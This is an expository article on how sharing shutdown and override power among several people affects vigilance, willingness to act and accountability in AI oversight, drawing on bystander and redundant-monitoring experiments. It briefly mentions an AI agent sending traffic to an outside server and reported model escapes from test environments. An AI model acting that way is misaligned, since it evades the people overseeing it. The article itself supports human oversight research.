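# Responsibility diffusion in multi-person AI shutdown and override procedures

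## What changes when several people share the power to stop a machine

Diffusion of responsibility is the tendency of people to feel less obliged to act when others could act too. Psychologists know it mainly from studies of bystanders at emergencies, but it can arise wherever several people hold the same power, including the power to stop an AI system. They might share the power to shut down a system, training run or evaluation altogether, or to override a single decision by blocking or replacing it while the system keeps running. In either case, each person may watch less closely, wait for somebody else to act, or escape blame afterwards. They may also catch one another's mistakes and refuse to join in a rash or malicious act, which is a good reason to share the power.

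Suppose a company leaves an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code) running overnight in a closed test environment. Monitoring software detects traffic from the agent to an outside server and alerts three people on call: an engineer, a security analyst and the researcher who set up the test. Any of them can halt the agent with one command, but an hour later it is still running. The engineer thought the traffic looked bad, saw that the other two had the same alert, and left it to them. The analyst opened the shared channel, found nobody alarmed, and concluded that the traffic was harmless. The researcher, knowing that two colleagues were also watching, skimmed the dashboard and missed the warning.

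### From warning to confirmed stop

To stop the agent, somebody has to notice the warning, interpret it, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the agent has stopped. The first four steps follow a general framework for human oversight of AI from Gaube, Langer and colleagues' *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system and intervene when its risks require it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their framework, overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and the effects of the intervention shape what they monitor next.

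The most obvious benefit of adding people is that one may notice what another misses. The benefit shrinks if each person watches less carefully, and adding people can do harm if the organisation splits the evidence among them. Gaube and colleagues list hidden, delayed and fragmented cues among the factors that degrade monitoring. For example, if only the engineer can see the network traffic and only the researcher knows the agent's instructions, neither may have reason for alarm, even though they would if they combined what they know.

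A colleague who knows the system can help interpret an odd signal by explaining it or by pointing out that the reassuring explanation doesn't fit. A colleague who stays silent is more dangerous, because others may assume that person has checked and found no problem.

A group can restrain a hasty member, but it takes longer to decide. The difficulty, according to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), a Scientific American article, is that people may have to judge whether a stop is warranted before they have all the information. One answer is to settle part of the decision beforehand. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that whoever deploys an agent should set its rules and escalation conditions before it starts, including tripwires and uncertainty thresholds that bring in a human. If three people have already agreed that unexplained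 outside traffic means a halt, they have less to argue about when it occurs.

Giving several people a working control also protects against one of them being asleep or out of reach. After someone uses a control, one colleague can check the result while another handles the incident, but each may instead assume that the other has checked. The check matters because cutting grid power may not stop the machine. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and on-site backup power kept them running.

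### Vigilance, willingness to act and accountability

Sharing the power to stop a machine can affect three outcomes, which don't always rise or fall together. Vigilance is how closely people watch and check. Willingness to act is a person's readiness to stop the system when they suspect trouble but could be wrong. Gaube and colleagues link it to a person's tolerance for risk and sense of responsibility, and list it separately from authority, skill and awareness of the situation. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge or sanction it. People give this explanation after the event, but expecting to give it may influence what they do beforehand.

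Adding overseers does not necessarily improve accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approves three hundred of a system's proposals a day. Such a reviewer is what the researcher M. C. Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a system's failure without having had the authority or information to prevent it. The book argues that under European data protection law, the organisation remains accountable whatever the reviewer approves. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes oversight, which can stop an action, from governance, which holds an organisation accountable for it.

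Logicians use "diffusion of responsibility" to describe who is to blame, not what anyone feels. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), a person is responsible if they could have prevented the outcome, and responsibility diffuses when more than one person is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both pollute. When both do, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not polluting. The three people on call are in the same position, since any of them could have halted the agent. If the company had required all three to agree on a halt and none of them had acted, no one could have stopped the agent by acting alone, so nobody would be responsible by this test.

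Both papers treat diffusion in this sense as generally undesirable. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) has nearly the opposite aim, a procedure in which at least *k* agents are responsible whenever harm occurs, where *k* is the degree of mutual oversight the designer wants. The formal definitions can't settle whether several responsible people will be more careful than one or will each leave the care to the rest, because that is a question about behaviour.

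### Unwillingness, missing information and missing authority

None of the three people on call acted, but their reasons differed. The engineer showed diffusion of responsibility, because he believed that something was wrong but felt less obliged to deal with it when others could. The analyst showed pluralistic ignorance, in which each person takes the others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. She would have halted the agent if she had believed the alert. The researcher showed social loafing, which is putting less effort into a shared task than into a task done alone, and never got far enough to form a view. According to *Lean back or lean in?*, a study of human–robot teams, loafing becomes likely when nobody can attribute the result to a particular member.

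The same silence could have had causes unrelated to the group, such as missing information. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and reviewed the results, but none of their checks turned up the one fact that would have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The participants were actively checking rather than waiting for somebody else, and adding colleagues who ran the same tests might have changed little.

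Lack of authority can also keep people from acting. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the electricity to stop an escaped AI system. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. An official with no quick, legal way to cut the power might look like a bystander despite being willing to act.

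A useful test is to ask what the same person would have done if on call alone.

| Cause of inaction | Would the person have acted alone? | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | More likely, with nobody else to leave it to | Name one person who must respond to each alert |
| Social loafing | More likely, after a closer look | Record who checked what |
| Pluralistic ignorance | More likely, with no silent colleagues to copy | Collect each person's judgement before they see the others' |
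| Missing information | No | Better evidence, and training in how to read it |
| Missing authority | No | Permission and working controls |

Real cases seldom allow a test for diffusion of responsibility, because nobody can rerun an accident with a smaller crew. Several causes may also act together, and an investigator who finds one may stop looking for others. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four uses of AI, including hiring. In the hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds revealed a risk of diffusion between two formally designated overseers. It is useful to find such a weakness in the assignment of roles early, but the finding doesn't show that either overseer had held back.

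### Ways of splitting the decision

The three people on call work in parallel, meaning that they have the same task at the same time and each could do it alone. This is one form of human redundancy, in which two or more people have the same checking task so that one catches what another misses. An organisation can also arrange checks in sequence, so that a second person examines what the first has passed. Each may then rely on the other's check.

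When power is split by level of command, people nearer the system have smaller powers than those above them. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a single reading by an AI tool, a governance committee limits the tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends its use for the affected conditions. The radiologist sees the errors first but can't withdraw the tool, and the clinical lead, who can, may not learn of them until somebody reports them. This arrangement can fail if people near the system wait for orders from superiors who are waiting for their reports.

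Teams can divide oversight by expertise. An operator may monitor individual outputs, a subject expert may review borderline cases, developers may track the system's behaviour over weeks, and a compliance officer may monitor interactions between operators and developers. Gaube and colleagues consider this division often necessary for effective oversight, provided the organisation explicitly assigns each task. Because the specialists' checks don't overlap, an operator looking at one output at a time probably won't catch a slow drift in the system's behaviour that the developers miss.

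Finally, the decision may be split across organisations. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it, must assign competent people to the job. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) identifies a mismatch in this division. The provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but the deployer controls many of the conditions that produce the bias.

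The power to issue an order and the means to carry it out may also belong to different bodies. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls whoever has technical control over a stopping mechanism its "intervention owner", and notes that this may not be the company that developed or owns the AI. Whoever orders a stop must therefore know where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to reach them. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein.

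### Two rules and four decisions

Under an all-must-agree rule, an action happens only if every authorised person consents, while under an any-one-can-act rule, any authorised person can take the action alone. An all-must-agree rule for taking an action is therefore an any-one-can-act rule for preventing it, and vice versa. Whether a rule is cautious depends on which action it governs. Requiring everyone's consent to release a model lets any one person block the release, but requiring it to shut the model down lets any one person keep it running.

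Requiring everyone to agree to a release guards against one person's haste or malice but usually causes delay. In an emergency shutdown, avoiding delay may matter most, which favours letting any one person act. That argument is weaker for broader shutdowns. Feldgoise and colleagues contrast disconnecting a single chip with disconnecting an entire data centre, and warn that broader interventions may cause more collateral damage. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that the software company MuleSoft sells a tool that lets one operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. A company might reasonably let anyone halt one agent but require a second person's approval to halt every customer's agents.

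An override depends more on knowledge of the particular case than a shutdown does. The radiologist looking at a scan is better placed than a committee to correct the machine's reading of it, and the correction mostly affects one patient. If any one person can restart a stopped system, whoever is least worried can undo a colleague's stop within minutes. Requiring everyone to agree to a restart prevents this but makes each stop longer, and people may hesitate to stop the system if they know a false alarm will keep it down for a day.

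Some arrangements fall between the two rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown "in consultation with" two other senior officials, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Consultation gives the others a say without requiring their consent.

### Why the question is live, and how little direct evidence there is

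The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026). It was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Klaassen and Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remains unclear who would trigger such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build, but that there is little incentive to use one because a shutdown would hurt competitiveness and disrupt operations.

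No controlled experiment appears to have compared groups with individuals deciding whether to shut down an advanced AI system. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on human oversight in general as split between controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks and largely conceptual work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports very little experimental research on whether people put in less effort when they share a checking task, and most of it studies pairs working in parallel.

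The closest evidence comes from crisis exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour scenario that RAND ran four times in 2025, with eleven to fourteen people in each group. The participants, who included current and former US officials, played members of the National Security Council responding to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Their preferred responses depended on whom they blamed and were often incompatible. They favored confronting China if it was behind the attack, but cooperating with it quickly if a rogue AI was. In the second half, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Participants wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, but thought the United States lacked both the plan and the means to carry it out.

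Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe three similar exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. Without agreed triggers for declaring a crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Diffusion of responsibility could have caused that delay, but so could uncertainty about what was happening. Neither set of exercises tested individuals alone on the same scenario, so they can't show how much of the difficulty came from deciding as a group.

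Most of the evidence comes by analogy from people who monitor industrial plants, guard nuclear weapons, drill for oil or treat patients. The analogy is strongest for human problems, such as when a junior employee hesitates to contradict a senior one, and weaker where it depends on a clear moment of decision, such as a launch order. Baum and colleagues point out that an AI agent may instead take many small actions, each of little consequence, whose combined harm becomes visible only afterwards.

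## Bystander experiments: who acts when others could

The engineer who saw an alert and left it to two colleagues behaved much like some of the students in an experiment at New York University. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané set out to explain why witnesses to an emergency may do nothing. They cited press reports that 38 people watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964 and that none of them called the police. Those reports were badly wrong, though the experiment doesn't depend on them. *The New York Times* admitted in 2016 that it had exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived, and police records show that some people tried to call for help, according to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*.

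### A seizure over the intercom

Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, expecting to discuss the personal problems of college life with other students. The experimenter said that separate rooms would spare them embarrassment and that he would not be listening. A switching device kept only one microphone on at a time. The other voices were recordings. The first speaker mentioned, with obvious embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and said that he was going to die. The recording broke off after 125 seconds.

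Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening. The switching device kept students from talking to the others or finding out what they were doing, so any effect of group size had to come from the belief that others could act, not from seeing or hearing them fail to act. An assistant sat at the end of the corridor. The researchers timed how long each student took to leave the room and stopped the experiment after six minutes.

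| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported the seizure before it ended | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The groups were small, and the 31% in the bottom row is four people out of thirteen. Still, the differences are large, and more time would probably not have closed the gap, since no student who had failed to go for help within three minutes ever went. Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually went, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening.

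Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help, torn between guilt about doing nothing and fear of overreacting, looking foolish and ruining the experiment. When asked afterwards, students who believed that others were listening said this had not affected what they did. If people can't detect this influence on themselves, interviewing operators after an incident may not reveal it either.

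Darley and Latané gave three reasons why people might be less likely to help when others are present. Each person may feel less obliged to help, expect a smaller share of the blame, or assume that somebody is already helping. Only the first is diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, and the experiment could not separate it from the other two. If operators in an AI shutdown hold back because they assume a colleague has already halted the agent, a status display showing that it is still running should be enough to correct them. The display would help much less if operators know the agent is running but feel that stopping it is somebody else's job.

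### A room filling with smoke

In another experiment from 1968, Latané and Darley let people see one another. Participants filled in questionnaires in a small room, some alone and some with two other people. After a few minutes, the experimenters released white smoke through a vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it filled the room, according to a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College. Three-quarters of the participants who were alone reported the smoke. When the other two people were actors told to ignore it, only one participant in ten reported it. When all three people were real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three of eight groups.

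The smoke threatened the participants themselves, so they had a selfish reason to act even if they felt no responsibility for anyone else. They could also see the people beside them go on writing, so they could have fallen into pluralistic ignorance, the analyst's mistake in the on-call example. This could not have happened over the intercom. Diffusion of responsibility may also have played a part in the smoke experiment, because each participant could have left the reporting to the other two.

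Someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups of three. If each member had been as likely to report it as a person alone, and had decided independently, the figure would have been about 98%. Eight groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the shortfall is so large that putting people together seems to have reduced the chance that anyone would act at all.

### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

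*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from research between the 1960s and 2010, covering more than 7,700 participants. Overall, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect by the usual standards. The reduction was smaller when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when stepping in carried a physical risk rather than some other kind.

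In an experiment led by Fischer, the bystander effect was weaker when the emergency was more dangerous. Participants saw a man become violent and could go to help a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6% of those sitting with another person did, The Psychologist reported. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. One explanation is that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt. Another is that companions become useful when there may be a fight. Fischer and colleagues also found a weaker bystander effect where others could offer physical support, for example when all the bystanders were men or when they knew one another.

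In one version of the seizure experiment, Darley and Latané led students to believe that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five students in this condition reported the seizure before it ended, although they could have left it to him. Five people are too few to show whether another bystander's expertise affects reporting, and expertise may have been irrelevant to this task, since anyone can walk down a corridor and fetch an experimenter.

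Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than actors told to stay passive. Real colleagues have no such instructions, so experiments that use these actors probably overstate how much people inhibit one another.

Later researchers disagree about how far danger explains the pattern. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of the people who watched a police officer kill Floyd in 2020, treats the meta-analysis as evidence that the bystander effect disappears in violent emergencies and may even reverse. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of research using video, cites a study in which the level of danger did not affect how likely bystanders were to intervene. Results also vary between kinds of emergency. *A Systematic Review Exploring Variables Related to Bystander Intervention in Sexual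 Violence* covers 17 studies that considered the presence of other bystanders. Some found that it discouraged people from acting, and others found that it encouraged them.

Two findings cited in *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* may help explain the disagreement. In one study, people who read about an incident were more likely to say that they would freeze, or do nothing out of fear, if they imagined being the only bystander. In another, people judged mild violence less serious when more passengers were present. Having other people around may therefore make bystanders less afraid to act once they know something is wrong, but it may also falsely reassure them if they don't yet know.

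### One person's chance and the group's chance

Someone having a seizure needs only one listener to fetch help, and an AI agent that any operator can halt needs only one operator to halt it. For both, the number that matters is the chance that at least one person acts. Darley and Latané calculated it from their data. If each of *n* people acts with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is

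1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

A single listener had an 85% chance of reporting the seizure before it ended. With two listeners, each was 62% likely to act, so the chance that at least one would act is 86% if they decide independently. With five, each was 31% likely to act, and the same calculation gives 84%. The drop in each person's likelihood of acting almost exactly offset the larger number of listeners. Under the same assumption, three people on call would match one person who acts 85% of the time if each had only a 47% chance of acting.

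Having more people present did not make up for their slower response, however. Forty-five seconds after the seizure began, a single listener had about an even chance of having gone for help, while nobody in the groups of five would have gone. A delay of a minute or two might be harmless if an AI agent is slowly using up a budget, but disastrous if it is copying files to an outside server.

Evidence from street violence is more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious assaults. An intervention was any attempt by a bystander to calm the conflict, for instance by making pacifying gestures, stepping between the parties or pulling an aggressor away. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the conflicts, though on average fewer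 than four of the roughly sixteen present did so. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would intervene by about 10%.

Philpot and colleagues did not measure whether each person became less likely to act as the crowd grew, but Liebst, Philpot and colleagues did in *Social relations and presence of others affect bystander intervention*, using footage of 81 assaults in Copenhagen. They had expected the danger to reverse the bystander effect, but each person was less likely to step in when more people were present. Somebody still intervened in 85% of the assaults. A social tie to someone in the fight mattered much more than crowd size, multiplying a bystander's odds of intervening by more than twenty. Liebst and colleagues also counted joining the fight as intervening, so not all of these interventions were helpful.

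These studies record real behaviour, but they can't establish cause. A fight that draws a crowd may differ from one that doesn't, and many of the bystanders had probably been drinking. The emergencies were also easy to recognise, whereas participants in the smoke-filled room had to work out whether there was an emergency, and groups there did worse than individuals. The formula assumes independent decisions, which is reasonable for listeners who can't communicate. It fails when people judge the situation by one another's reactions, because a single wrong impression can then stop everyone from acting.

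### Giving one person the job

Thomas Moriarty published two field experiments in 1975 on what happens when somebody accepts responsibility beforehand. On a New York beach, an accomplice sat down near a sunbather and later walked away, leaving a radio behind. A second accomplice then took it. Four of the twenty sunbathers who had not been asked to watch the first accomplice's things tried to stop the thief, compared with nineteen of the twenty who had agreed to watch them. Moriarty found a similar difference when he staged the theft of a suitcase in a restaurant.

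A brief promise was enough to change what most of the sunbathers did, even though they were strangers to the owner, had no training and stood to gain nothing. Part of the change may have come from vigilance. A person who has agreed to watch a radio is more likely to notice when somebody takes it, and knows that the taker isn't the owner.

Moriarty's experiments support naming one person who must respond to each alert. They offer less support for telling a whole team that everyone is responsible, because he asked one person at a time. If the owner had asked three sunbathers together, each might have relied on the other two. Operators who share an on-call rota are more like that hypothetical group than the individuals in the experiments, even though each operator has a formal duty.

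### Feeling less in control of one's own action

The presence of others may affect people even when they do act. In *Beyond self-serving bias*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017) studied the sense of agency, the feeling of control over one's actions and their consequences. Participants felt less control over the outcomes of their own actions when another person could also have acted, even though it was always obvious who had caused the outcome. A brain signal that normally follows feedback was also weaker, which suggests that they paid less attention to the results. If operators react the same way, the person who halts an agent might be less careful to confirm that it has stopped.

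In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) used a game that resembles a shutdown decision. A balloon inflated at an unpredictable speed towards a pin. Participants lost 1 to 30 points if they stopped it, generally fewer the longer they waited, and 80 to 99 if it burst. In half of the 60 rounds a partner could also stop the balloon, and if the partner did, the participant lost nothing. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone wants someone to act but would prefer it to be someone else. Participants believed the partner was a person they had just met, but it was a computer program.

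In rounds they had stopped themselves, the 20 participants in the main analysis rated their control over the result about half a point lower on a scale from 1 to 8 when the partner could have acted. But the balloon burst less often when the task was shared, in about 6 of 30 rounds compared with 10 of 30 solo rounds. The partner stopped it in about 7 of the shared rounds, so participants stopped it themselves in roughly 17, compared with 20 when alone. Because a program controlled when the partner would act, the experiment can't show how often two real people would each have left the balloon to the other.

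Beyer and colleagues suggest that wondering what the partner will do interferes with a person's own decision, which makes the action feel less like their own. Brain scans showed more activity during shared rounds in areas associated with thinking about other people's minds. However, when the researchers tested one of these areas, they found no evidence that its activity accounted for the lower ratings.

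People also feel less in control when their partner is a robot. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, repeated the game with Cozmo, a small robot that could stop the balloon by tapping a cube. The 30 participants rated their control at 6.2 when the robot could act and 6.5 when they played alone. Another 30 people played with a faulty air pump, which could also stop the balloon by breaking down but did not significantly reduce their sense of control. In a further experiment, a robot and a human partner lowered the ratings by similar amounts.

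Many AI agents already run under automated monitors that can halt them. An operator who thinks of such a monitor as a colleague might feel less in control than one who thinks of it as a fuse, but this may not make the operator slower to act. Participants in the robot experiment felt less in control when the robot could also act, yet they did not wait longer to stop the balloon, which reached about the same size either way.

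Shutdown procedures often have one person give the order and another carry it out. *Only giving orders?* describes an experiment in which participants took turns commanding each other, and some actions delivered an electric shock. The researchers measured the sense of agency indirectly, by asking participants to estimate the time between an action and its result. A longer estimate indicates a weaker sense of agency. Participants who followed an order gave longer estimates than those who chose freely, even though the order came from a fellow participant. An engineer who halts a system on a manager's instruction may likewise feel less responsible for the result, but the experiment did not test whether people in that position are less careful.

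### From students to operators on duty

None of these experiments involved trained operators who shared a duty to stop a machine. *Changes of Causal Attribution by a Co-actor in Situations of Obvious Causality* cites research identifying diffusion of responsibility as a problem in medicine, so training and professional duty probably don't eliminate it. It is harder to say how much they reduce it, because some differences between a control room and the laboratory would increase diffusion and others would decrease it.

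Several differences should make operators more likely to act than the students were. Operators know that responding to alarms is their job, whereas the students had come to talk about college life and had no role in an emergency. Operators also know their colleagues, and in the meta-analysis the bystander effect was weaker among bystanders who were not strangers. Operators can talk to one another, which Darley and Latané thought might counteract diffusion of responsibility. The organisation can usually establish who was on shift and who saw the alert, so operators have less reason than an anonymous student to expect that blame will be divided among the group.

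The nature of the emergency may make operators less ready to act. A man heard choking over an intercom plainly needs help, but unexpected network traffic might be an attack, a misconfiguration or a harmless update. This is closer to the smoke experiment than to a street fight. Operators are rarely in physical danger, but by acting they risk embarrassment, a colleague's annoyance or the loss of an expensive training run. Fischer and colleagues found a stronger bystander effect under these conditions. Just as the students feared ruining the experiment, operators may fear ruining a run on which their company has spent weeks.

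Talking also helps only if people say what they think. When nobody has written anything in a channel, people can take the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, just as participants in the smoke-filled room were reassured by the calm faces around them.

Operators face alarms repeatedly, whereas the students in the bystander experiments faced a single unexpected emergency. Practice may help operators recognise a real problem, but after many false alarms they may learn to ignore it. The experiments also begin once something has caught people's attention, so they provide little evidence about social loafing among people who watch the same screens for hours.

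People who have recognised an emergency still need to coordinate. According to *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, researchers have focused on whether a lone person steps in and know little about how bystanders work together. The video research reviewed in *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* suggests that larger groups are better at calming a fight when they coordinate. In a control room, coordinating would mean deciding who halts the agent, who checks that it has stopped and who tells the people affected.

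The finding that somebody usually acts applies only where any one person can act alone. The students and the bystanders in the street could each fetch help without the others' consent. If all the operators must agree to a shutdown, each additional operator is another person whose hesitation can prevent it.

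## Does a second checker catch more? Control-room experiments and hospital double checks

Somebody has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can hesitate over a shutdown. A seizure or a room full of smoke attracts attention by itself, but people who supervise a machine spend most of their time confirming that it is working properly. Airlines, power plants and hospitals often assign two people to such checks. If each person independently catches 70% of faults, the pair should catch 91%, but social loafing may reduce that gain.

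### Watching a reliable machine in pairs

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin studied this problem with a simulated chemical plant. Each participant does three jobs at once on a computer: ordering chemicals by mental arithmetic, exchanging coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order, and supervising an automated system that displays its diagnosis of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it is about to take. To check a diagnosis fully, the participant clicks on two instrument readings. Anyone who finds an error switches the chamber to manual control. If the participant does nothing for five seconds, the diagnosis disappears and another soon follows. The software logs every click, so the researchers can measure how much people check instead of inferring it from their mistakes.

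Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, used a task of this kind with 46 participants in three groups. The first group worked alone. The second believed a crewmate was monitoring the same process in parallel. The third believed this too, but also expected the researchers to track each person's monitoring and report it to them afterwards. The second group checked significantly less than the other two and was more likely to miss the system's unexpected failures. The prospect of individual feedback reduced this social loafing.

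Two people who each check less may still check more between them than one diligent person. The early Berlin experiments couldn't show whether this was true, because participants working alone did so well that a pair had little room to improve on them. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared pairs with individuals in a study of 36 participants. Those who shared the task sat next to their crewmate, separated by a partition, and could not talk. The researchers told them that only the pair's combined result would count, and that neither would learn of an error the other had found.

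| Who was checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| Each person with a crewmate | 85 |
| Both crewmates combined | 125 |

The difference between 112 and 125 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that sharing the task had not made the system more reliable. That conclusion is a little too strong, because pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked compared with 32 for people working alone, and an experiment this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. Loafing still meant that the pairs got only about half of the gain they might have had. Two people working independently, each checking as much as a person working alone, would have covered about 137 diagnoses.

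Most of the pairs' advantage came in the first eight minutes of a 48-minute session. After that, participants working alone gradually checked more, while those with a crewmate gradually checked less. Nobody knows whether the two trends would continue through an eight-hour shift. Because the automated system never failed, the experiment measured checking but not how many failures people caught.

Cymek's two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also measured how many failures participants found. Participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and the combined results of a pair were no better than one person's. Those who shared the task but expected feedback on their own performance checked and detected failures about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person alone.

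The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to keep people working. An organisation could try this by recording which alerts each operator opened and what evidence they examined, and telling operators it will discuss the record with them. The effect might wear off if the discussions never take place. Operators might also learn to open the evidence without reading it, which a log of clicks would not reveal.

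In the 2016 experiment, participants with a crewmate checked a quarter less than those who worked alone, but reported feeling just as motivated and just as responsible for the monitoring task. Like the students in the seizure experiment, they may not have noticed that the presence of others affected them.

### Checking after somebody else

When people check in sequence, as when one nurse calculates a dose and another recalculates it, the organisation must decide whether the second checker should see the first one's result (a non-blinded check) or work without it (a blinded check).

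*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* summarises experiments in which Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and non-blinded double checks in 2022. Participants inspected the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. In the blinded version, both checkers put in at least as much effort as people working alone. In the non-blinded version, second checkers who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked much less than people working alone and found fewer defects. They didn't put the saved effort into the parallel task for which they alone were responsible, so they weren't just shifting their attention to where it was more useful. First checkers, who knew that somebody would see their verdicts, did not reduce their effort. In both versions, the two checkers together still found more defects than one person did.

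Cymek then tested whether the same thing happens when people have nothing else to do. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy*, participants searched 320 imitation mammograms for a letter E, which they had to tell apart from the letter F. They had to move a small sharpening tool over each blurred image to see it clearly, so the software could record how much of the image they had examined. Only one image in ten contained an E, because real cancers are rare and people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

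The blinded experiment, with 60 participants, showed no sign of loafing. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working independently at the solo rate.

In the non-blinded experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that they believed a partner had made but that the software had placed. The software marked every target correctly in the first three-quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, to imitate a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

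| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found, out of nine per quarter | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Non-blinded: seconds spent per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 16.0 |
| Non-blinded: targets found, out of nine in the last quarter | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Non-blinded: false alarms in all 320 images | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. When the marks stopped, they found about as many targets as a solo inspector. They did much better than the second checkers in the chemical plant, perhaps because the inspectors had no competing tasks. The figures for pairs are less certain, because Cymek calculated them by adding together the results of people who had never exchanged marks. Real first inspectors found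 less than half of the targets, and a second inspector who saw such incomplete results might have worked harder.

The first checker's apparent reliability affects how well the second checker works, according to earlier experiments that Cymek reviews. Conte and Jacobs found in 1997 that people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a study by Bertović, inspectors looked for flaws in ultrasonic images of a copper component. Those who had heard that the first inspector was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who had not. The first inspector had missed a third of the flaws, and seeing this probably influenced them more than the reputation. *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) reports on *Lean back or lean in?*, in which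 people inspected circuit boards that a robot had already checked. They searched as thoroughly as people working alone but caught fewer defects later on, once they had seen the robot flag many correctly.

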